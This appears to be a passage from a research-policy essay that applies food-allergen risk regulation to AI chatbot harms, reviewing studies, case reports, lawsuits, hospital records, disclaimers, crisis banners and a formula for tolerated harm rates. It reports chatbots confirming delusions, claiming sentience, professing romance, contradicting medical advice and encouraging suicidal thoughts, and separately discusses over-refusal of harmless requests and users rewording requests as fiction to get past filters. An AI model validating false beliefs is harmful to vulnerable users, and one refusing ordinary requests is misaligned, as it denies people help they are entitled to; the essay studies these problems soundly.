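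They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of the traffic. An overall average for Claude therefore understates the rate in personal conversations.

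Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, and more than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose check on the number of severe cases, because a moderate conversation graded as severe still counts as a match. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 1,100 of these were severe. If the model had graded one in five moderate cases as severe, it would have roughly doubled the severe count. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates.

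The word "potential" matters because Claude's response may have no effect on the user. When Claude tells someone that their neighbours are spying on them, the person may not believe it, or may already have been certain of it. To find actual effects, the researchers looked for signs of them within the same conversation. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent, the user showed signs of having followed Claude's suggestions and regretted it.

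Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the figures aren't counts of injuries, because the actions ranged from cancelling a subscription to ending a relationship, and a transcript rarely shows whether the person would have done the same anyway.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they project about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They consider 100 million a conservative figure. The projection is uncertain because it applies Claude's rates to a chatbot that may attract different people and respond to them differently. A service that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate.

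The study also comes close to measuring a subgroup harm rate. Moderate or severe potential for harm and signs of actual harm were both more common among more vulnerable users. The method may explain part of this pattern, because long, personal conversations give the grader more evidence of both vulnerability and harm. Still, the pattern is consistent with the basic reason for setting a separate limit for vulnerable people.

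In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average only where users had acted against their own values by following Claude's suggestions or moral judgements, and many of these users had expressed regret.

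A developer therefore can't rely on complaints to find this kind of harm. Unlike an allergic person with hives, someone whose delusion Claude has just confirmed may be delighted with the response and not know that anything is wrong. Training a model on user ratings could make the problem worse, although Sharma and colleagues found that one of Anthropic's standard training signals neither encouraged nor discouraged such responses much.

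### Case reports

Doctors have published a few detailed accounts of patients who became psychotic while using chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his chats suggest that the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to drugs.

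Other cases have similar complications. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who developed a delusion during heavy chatbot use. She was also taking antidepressants and stimulants, which can occasionally cause psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after his diagnosis, so this use can't have started his illness, though it may have interfered with his recovery.

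A case report with a chat log can show exactly what the chatbot wrote and whether the delusion began before or after the chatbot wrote it. This is good evidence of how harm might happen, but it can't show what would have happened to the same patient without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far suggests mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. There is also still little evidence. Only seven of the 119 articles on mental health harms in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) dealt mainly with psychosis.

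Case reports also provide no denominator for calculating a harm rate, because doctors write up the patients who became ill and not the users who stayed well. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis with the same limitation. The analysis found that chatbots frequently reinforced dangerous beliefs, but it included only users who were already delusional.

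A harm rate can also have the wrong denominator. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One forensic psychiatrist said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges. That is nearly 7 percent, but the people she evaluated are very different from ordinary users.

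Researchers also miss many deaths from food allergy, as shown by the review that found only eight usable cases. Allergists can manage without a full count because they use feeding trials to measure how many people react to a known dose. For chatbots, most of the evidence comes from the incomplete reports.

### Lawsuits

By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law filed the case in October and announced two other suits at the same time (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Eight American states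 also sued OpenAI that week, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of injuries. Before suing, a family has to find the chats, suspect a connection to the injury, and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Publicity about one lawsuit can also prompt others, so filings can rise even when injuries don't.

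A lawsuit can reveal more than a case report because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal documents. A judgment could then establish what caused one person's death by the civil standard of proof, which is usually that the claim is more likely true than not. That standard works poorly for a small increase in risk across many people. If a chatbot raised every user's risk of suicide by 20 percent, it would account for one in six suicides among its users, but no family could win on that statistic alone.

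### Hospital records

Two research groups have searched the records of whole psychiatric services, which provide a rough denominator for calculating rates. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for AI-related words in notes written at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

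The 28 affected patients were 0.013 percent of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care. Elsewhere, the paper gives this figure as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, which can't be right if the denominator is everyone in care. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of the patients had that diagnosis, the rate among them would be about 0.26 percent, twenty times as high.

Bergson and colleagues also write that their result converges with OpenAI's estimates, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. OpenAI estimated how many users or messages show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, whatever the cause, while the hospital study covered more than three years and counted patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

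Of the 28 patients, 17 (61 percent) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. This may be because people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable to chatbots, or because doctors ask more questions when a patient first becomes ill and so hear more about chatbots. The reviewers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in most cases, and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

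The Danish study found a higher rate, about 0.07 percent. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. This count covered suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania as well as delusions. PsyPost reports that 11 of the 38 had worsened delusions, or about 0.02 percent of those screened, which is much closer to the American figure.

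Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, called the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. A comparison from Tennessee supports this. In the New York Times survey, one Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number that the record search found at Vanderbilt in more than three years. The psychologist may see unusually many such patients, but may also ask about chatbots more often than most colleagues.

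The studies have other problems besides undercounting. Neither establishes how many patients used chatbots at all, so neither can give a rate per user. Some of the patients they counted might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Both research groups accept that their studies can't establish cause.

### What it would take to show cause

Suicides are difficult to interpret because many users will die this way whatever the chatbot does. If the suicide rate were 10 per 100,000 people a year, 90,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it in their last weeks, and some of those conversations would look terrible afterwards.

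If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk of suicide by 1 percent, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths a year. The case reports and lawsuits might look much the same either way, because they don't include suicides that were prevented.

Researchers could compare suicide rates among chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots. To have a good chance of detecting a 20 percent increase, they would need to follow more than 4 million people in each group for a year. To detect a 1 percent increase, they would need about 157,000 suicides in each group, more than would occur among all of ChatGPT's users in a year. They would also have to allow for the possibility that some people turn to chatbots because they are lonely or distressed, and so already at risk.

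Studies of milder outcomes could be much smaller. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to keep talking, then recording how they sleep that night. As with mood questionnaires, researchers would still have to show that these measures predict serious harm.

### Who holds the data

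Bad outputs are hard to connect with injuries because OpenAI and Anthropic have the conversations but usually don't learn what happened to the user. Hospitals, which have records of who became ill, seldom have the chats.

Outsiders can check very little of what the companies report. As Diel and colleagues note, nobody has independently verified OpenAI's prevalence figures, which come from its own classifiers. Anthropic has published the instructions it gave its grading models, so outsiders can criticize the method and other companies could apply it to their own traffic. But outside researchers can't rerun it on the 1.5 million conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to release the conversations, but a company could still publish its detectors' error rates or let an auditor check a sample under supervision.

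Human review inside AI companies also has limits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

Some researchers plan to get the chats from patients instead. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study in which the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford will compare chat logs from people with mental illness against their treatment records. Morrin and colleagues propose a larger version, in which clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate their transcripts, and researchers link these to later hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Patients who share their chats may differ from those who refuse, and the sickest may be unable to consent. To estimate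 how many conversations lead to an injury, researchers would also need transcripts from users who stayed well.

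## Studies of AI warnings, crisis notices and refusals

A developer that doesn't know how many people its chatbot injures may add a warning instead of reducing the harm rate. A warning can justify a higher rate of bad outputs only if it prevents injuries by changing what people do. Suppose one in 100 exposures to bad advice injures someone, and a notice leads half of the people who would have been injured to disregard the advice or get help in time. The developer could then produce twice as many bad outputs without injuring more people.

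Chatbot companies use general disclaimers such as "can make mistakes", reminders that the user is talking to a machine or should take a break, and notices, such as a crisis helpline banner, that appear when software detects a risk. Researchers have tested some of these in short experiments that measured trust, attitudes or feelings of closeness, but not injuries.

### General disclaimers

Shoppers can respond to a "may contain peanuts" label by avoiding that product, but a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't show which answers are wrong. Users can act on it only by checking every answer or no longer using the chatbot.

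AI models have largely stopped putting disclaimers in their medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from the 2022 models, 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

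The starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may help a patient more than a statement about the model's qualifications. They also used the developers' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays around the conversation.

The reported share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match the study's own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type of image, and the four 2025 models averaged about 10 percent.

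Some early disclaimers were badly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can injure someone quickly. Disclaimers for images were better placed. GPT-4 Turbo added one for 34 percent of mammograms overall and 52 percent of the most suspicious ones.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou recommend a disclaimer in every medical output, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Putting a disclaimer in every output would repeat the food industry's mistake of overusing warnings, but adapting it to the risk is closer to the Codex rule for "may contain" labels. The study measured only how often disclaimers appeared, so it can't show whether their disappearance hurt anyone.

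Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people to test whether a more prominent disclaimer has more influence. Participants rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with no disclaimer and others with one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The differences between placements were not statistically significant. Because participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, their ratings are not a reliable measure of its effect.

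A few participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits, and trusted it more. Todkar also suggests that people have learned to ignore banners, but the survey didn't test repeated exposure. According to the literature summary in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), some studies of disclaimers found that they made users more cautious and less likely to over-rely on AI, while others found that experienced users were often unaffected.

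### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. A week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Each participant rated their support for a government policy from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for it.

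The researchers randomly assigned people to see no notice, a prominent "AI-generated" label, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade the user.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

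The label failed even though 98 percent of the people who saw it remembered it. In every group, including the one with no label, 98 or 99 percent knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. The instructions gave people new information, and those who read them argued back more.

The experiment covered a single conversation about policies on which people were fairly easy to persuade, and the researchers warn that the effect of revealing the instructions may weaken with repetition. It doesn't show that a notice would protect someone in a crisis, but it suggests that a useful notice has to give people information they don't already have, such as that the chatbot tends to agree with users even when they are wrong.

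A label can also affect how close people feel to a chatbot. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people who exchanged personal questions and answers with a partner online. When the researchers presented the AI as human, participants felt closer to it than to real people in the more emotional conversations. Labelling it as an AI reduced the closeness but didn't remove it. This result probably overstates the effect of reminding users that a chatbot is an AI, because the comparison group believed it was talking to a person, while someone who downloads a companion app already knows it is an AI.

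Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, two American researchers, argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may even hurt those who are isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper of February 2026. They point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing that the chatbots weren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it can't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Others are sad that their companion isn't real, so a reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier. The researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

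The paper's first point is well supported, and the British experiment agrees with it. The argument about harm is more speculative. Evidence that people are sad about a fact doesn't show that a brief reminder of it makes them sadder, and the warning about suicide relies partly on one young person's last message. The paper contains no new data. It doesn't oppose all reminders, but calls for research on when to send them and when to hold them back.

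Bores, a New York lawmaker, had already defended such reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, arguing that people know they are using an AI but gradually start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts that process. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that users already know, since people can know something without having it in mind. It doesn't address the objection that the interruption itself may be painful for lonely users. A trial could test both claims by randomly assigning adult users of companion apps to receive reminders or not, and tracking their distress, loneliness and hours of use.

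The chatbot's messages between reminders may matter more than the reminders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. Still, a notice every three hours is unlikely to outweigh the effect of a chatbot professing love between notices.

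There is less evidence about reminders to take a break. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025 but did not report their effect when it announced them. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), a study of 16 people using different tools for breaks from work, plain reminders were the least popular option for long-term use, and some participants found them monotonous and easy to ignore. The study is weak evidence about people who talk to an AI companion all night, because it looked at office workers who needed a rest.

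### Laws that require notices

American states began requiring these reminders before anyone had shown that they work. The two earliest laws, in New York and California, cover companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with the user over time. California has since replaced much of its rule.

| Law | Who must get the notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours |
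| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Users under 18, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | "Periodically" during long interactions |

The wording of the first two comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). SB 243 also requires a notice for any user who might reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, and a referral to a crisis service for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

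Other states have copied the three-hour interval. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island alongside New York as requiring a reminder every three hours for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors, as California does. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

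A reminder that appears after three hours misses many of the people it should protect, such as someone who talks to an AI companion for two hours every night. In New York, that person would instead see the opening notice up to 365 times a year, which is likely to teach them to ignore it. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* adds that the New York law doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute pause restarts the three-hour count.

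The penalties also resemble the incentives that led more food companies to use "may contain" labels. In New York, a company can be fined up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, and under SB 243 an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law penalises needless notices, whereas the Dutch draft rule on food labels would.

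SB 1119, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, relies less on notices. It sets default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic interest in a child. A time limit works even if the child ignores every warning, much as a limit on peanut protein protects a shopper who never reads labels. But time is a crude measure of dose, because a few minutes of encouragement to self-harm carries far more risk than an hour of homework help.

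The new law deletes SB 243's three-hour rule for minors but doesn't say when the deletion takes effect. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. California therefore seems likely to have neither the three-hour rule nor its replacement in force for the first half of 2027.

The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. When a company judges that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a helpline. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a less flexible rule, reporting that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

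The California Senate reviewed SB 243 in January 2026, less than two weeks after it took effect and too soon for anyone to have measured much of its impact. Industry groups quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) objected to tightening the law before anyone had observed how it worked in practice. From July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The count won't show how many users called a helpline, or how many referrals went to people who didn't need one. SB 1119 will add a more useful check by requiring companies to test, by 2028 and every two years after that, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

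### Crisis banners

A notice that appears only when a risk is detected gives the user more information than a permanent disclaimer, because most users seldom see the notice. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. When the model finds them, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline number or local resources, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. Fiction about suicide or self-harm also triggers the banner, so a novelist may see it repeatedly.

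The banner is a useful backup because the chatbot's own replies are sometimes inappropriate. In simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, up from 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't report how many people follow the banner's links, or whether those who do are safer afterwards. Without such data, a developer can't claim that the banner compensates for the 14 percent of scenarios in which the model didn't respond appropriately.

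Repetition may be a problem here too, mostly for the people who need the banner. A user who asks one question about a news story sees it once, while someone who is suicidal for months and talks to Claude every night may see it a hundred times. Like a doctor who sees repeated alerts about one patient, a person in crisis may stop responding to the same telephone number, especially after calling it once and finding it no help. The average click rate could hide this because it would mostly reflect first-time viewers.

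### The cost of refusing

A developer can also reduce harm by making the chatbot refuse more requests. This leads to over-refusal, in which the chatbot turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. In Anthropic's tests with single messages about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 refused 0.075 percent of harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, and responded inappropriately to 1.4 percent of clearly risky ones. Even the lower rate could produce many wrongful refusals, because harmless requests are probably much more common. If they outnumbered the risky ones by about 19 to 1, wrongful refusals would be as frequent as inappropriate responses to people at risk.

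These prompts were invented, and Anthropic ran them without the standing instructions Claude receives on its website. The low rate applies only to that topic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, has much broader safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimates that these safeguards trigger on about 5 percent of a user's ordinary queries and notes that the vast majority of requests aren't malicious. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said it was adjusting the biology and cybersecurity filters "to trigger less often on harmless requests".

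Because malicious requests are rare, most of these alarms are probably false. In the chat product, a false alarm is a fairly minor inconvenience because a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. But customers who use Fable through the API get a refusal.

Anthropic first planned to limit Fable's help with AI development without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints it made the safeguard visible, and warned that this would cause more false alarms. Users who can see that they have triggered a safeguard can reword the request until it gets through, so Anthropic has to flag a wider range of requests. A visible filter for suicidal messages could have the same weakness, since a user determined to get an answer could present the question as fiction.

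The cost of false alarms rises steeply as a developer tries to catch the last few cases of a rare risk. Suppose that 500 of one million conversations involve a suicidal user. That is 0.05 percent, the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. An invented detector has three settings:

| Setting | Suicidal users flagged | Other users flagged | Extra false alarms for each extra suicidal user found |
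|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 350 of 500 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Wider | 450 of 500 | 10,000 | 90 |
| Widest | 490 of 500 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Moving from the wider to the widest setting identifies 40 more suicidal users and flags 40,000 more people by mistake, or 1,000 for each additional suicidal user. This may be worthwhile if those 1,000 people only glance at a banner with a telephone number, but if a flag ends the conversation, they don't get an answer.

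Those people would disproportionately be bereaved relatives, nurses, crime writers and people who are distressed but not suicidal, because their messages can resemble a suicidal person's. If only one false alarm in ten involved someone in distress, the widest setting would turn away 5,000 distressed people, ten times the number of suicidal users in the sample. It would also turn away the 490 suicidal users it correctly identified, some of whom may have told nobody else.

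A harm rate per output misses the harm that refusals cause, because reviewers may well count a refusal as a harmless output. A developer could meet the limit by refusing to discuss suicide at all, much as some American bakeries complied with the sesame law by adding sesame to their products. Any limit on harmful answers to people in crisis needs a second limit on how often the chatbot refuses to help them.

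### How far food labels predict these results

As "may contain" labels suggest, a notice has little effect when it appears everywhere and says nothing new. The AI label in the British experiment had little effect for a different reason. Allergic shoppers often doubt that the allergen is present, but the participants believed the AI label and had no use for it. None of the experiments on AI notices described here followed people for weeks to see whether they stopped paying attention. Experience with food labels and clinical alerts suggests that people are likely to do so when notices seldom matter.

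Medical disclaimers in AI answers have declined, which we would not have expected from food labelling. Food companies have commercial reasons to add warnings, but AI developers have a reason to drop disclaimers, which take up space in an answer and may irritate the user. State laws that punish missing notices but not needless ones could now push developers towards adding warnings, as food companies do.

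Allergen labels and AI warnings differ most in who has to act on them. People with a peanut allergy usually know they have it, so an accurate label is enough for them to protect themselves. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has been reinforcing may read a warning about false beliefs and be certain it applies to someone else. So even an accurate, well-timed AI notice will probably prevent a smaller share of injuries than an accurate allergen label.

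For that reason, a regulator shouldn't accept a higher harm rate in exchange for a general disclaimer or a timed reminder. It might allow a somewhat higher rate for a crisis banner if the developer could show how much the banner helps. The developer could test this without withholding help from anyone, by randomly varying the banner's wording and timing and comparing how many people in each group contact a helpline. It could count people who have seen the banner many times separately from those seeing it for the first time.

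## Applying the allergen method to an AI system

Even if warnings seldom justify a higher harm rate, a regulator still has to decide how low the rate should be. Food regulators do this in six steps. They define who is sensitive and what counts as a reaction, plot a dose-response curve from feeding trials, and choose an acceptable point on it. They then convert that point into a limit for each food and allow a warning only when the food exceeds it. Unsafe answers to people at risk of suicide are a demanding test of these steps for AI.

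### Who is at risk and what counts as harm

Allergists can confirm an allergy with a feeding test, but a chatbot has only the user's messages to go on.

The best language models recognise plain statements of suicidal thoughts at least as well as most clinicians. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements into transcripts of therapy sessions and invented conversations, and asked 49 models and 8 clinicians to identify which were suicidal. After 200 turns of conversation, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians' average of 0.86 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

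Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests in which psychologists held long conversations with chatbots. Many did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. Mpathic, the company behind the tests, sells AI developers help with this problem, so it has a commercial interest in finding it.

A regulator can avoid diagnosing people by defining the group as a set of conversations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) do this for chatbots and self-harm in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They consider conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask how many each year involve a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. A developer could count these conversations in its logs, but would miss users who hide what they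 are planning.

Children are easier to define as a group because a parent can confirm a child's age. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Colorado and Georgia will require companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia will require this only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

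AI also has a workable equivalent of the allergists' criteria for a reaction. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test called VERA-MH, in which an AI model plays users whose suicide risk ranges from none to immediate and whose manner ranges from very open to very guarded. Clinicians rated the conversations on a standard form, and an AI judge used the same questions and instructions. The form also records which item first led to a bad rating, so a developer can see what to fix.

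The criteria have to cover chatbots that withdraw when someone mentions suicide, as well as those that encourage it. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that withdrawing may discourage the person from seeking further help or make them feel abandoned.

These criteria define a bad output and not an injury, since someone who has read an unsafe answer may be no worse off.

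### The missing response curve

It would be unethical to give people bad advice in a trial the way allergen researchers feed them allergens, so AI has no response curve. The nearest substitute is testing with simulated users. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that AI judges looked for, such as reinforcing a delusion. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic.

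The same simulated user can talk to every model, so models are much easier to compare than they would be using real conversations. The results show how often each model behaves badly, much as a laboratory test shows how much peanut is in a biscuit. But because a simulated user can't be injured, there is no equivalent of the feeding trials that show how much peanut is dangerous. According to Transluce, half of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Clinicians may therefore know that a behaviour is harmful but not whether it injures one person in 100 or one in 100,000.

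### A worked limit

Without a curve, a regulator can't choose a point such as the dose at which 5 percent of people react. It can choose a tolerated number of serious injuries instead and work backwards, using a single probability in place of the curve. Let *H* be the number of serious injuries tolerated in a year, *N* the number of vulnerable people the chatbot reaches, *m* the number of relevant outputs each of them receives in a year, and *s* the chance that a bad output leads to a serious injury. The highest acceptable share of bad outputs, *r*, is then

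*r* = *H* / (*N* × *m* × *s*).

The denominator is the number of injuries that would occur if every relevant output were bad. The number of outputs per person, *m*, has the same role as portion size in food. The more outputs a person receives, the lower the limit on each has to be. Converting a tolerated risk into a product limit therefore has a close equivalent in AI.

Suppose a regulator tolerates 10 serious injuries a year, and the chatbot reaches 1 million people at risk of suicide, each of whom receives 50 relevant outputs a year, for a total of 50 million. The last column uses the rule of three.

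| Chance that a bad output injures someone (*s*) | Highest acceptable rate (*r*) | Bad outputs allowed a year | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 100,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | about 150,000 |

The number of injuries is ten in every row. If bad outputs occurred independently, the share of vulnerable people receiving at least one during the year would range from nearly one in ten at the loosest limit to one in a thousand at the strictest.

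The trials must all come from the vulnerable subgroup. Even 150,000 trials is about a day's worth of that subgroup's outputs in this example, though finding them and grading them accurately would be harder.

The answer depends on the unknown *s*. A developer can estimate *N* and *m* at least roughly from its logs, and it can choose *H*, but published figures barely narrow the range for *s*. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. After removing duplicates and general commentary from one public database of AI incidents, they counted four people harmed that year. Four out of 4 million is one in a million, but the true figure is probably higher, since most injuries never reach the news.

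About 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If bad conversations with chatbots had caused all of those deaths, which is absurd, the chance of a death would be 1 in 80. This upper bound is more than 10,000 times the lower bound. In the formula, the lower bound gives a limit of 1 in 5, and the upper bound gives a limit of about 1 in 60,000.

Even these bounds are rough. They count conversations instead of outputs, and the estimate of 4 million relies on OpenAI's results from deliberately difficult conversations, which probably exaggerate how often chatbots respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range for *s* is that wide, so under their rule analysts should not estimate it yet.

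A regulator that needs a limit anyway could assume the worst case. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate the choice with self-harm. An assessor can take the upper end of the plausible range and probably overestimate the risk, or take the lower end to spare companies unnecessary rules. The EU's Code of Practice favours caution. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it asks developers to add a safety margin to their thresholds.

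A mistake in either direction could be serious. If the regulator assumed that 1 bad output in 10,000 injures someone and the true rate was 1 in 100, a chatbot that just met the limit would injure 1,000 people a year instead of 10. If the regulator made the opposite mistake, the chatbot would injure one person every ten years, but the developer might have met the stricter limit partly by turning away people who needed to talk.

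The rule for warnings has no good equivalent for a chatbot. A food that exceeds its action level can stay on sale with a warning label, but a label would do little for someone in crisis. If a chatbot exceeded its limit, the developer would have to fix the model, restrict what it does or withdraw it.

### Naming a tolerated number of deaths

The choice of ten injuries is a value judgement, and many people would object to making it at all. Some of the ten injured people would die, so a government that sets such a number accepts in advance that a product will contribute to the deaths of people who never agreed to the risk, some of them children. Developers could also treat the number as an allowance, and one that expected eight injuries this year might see no reason to spend money on preventing them.

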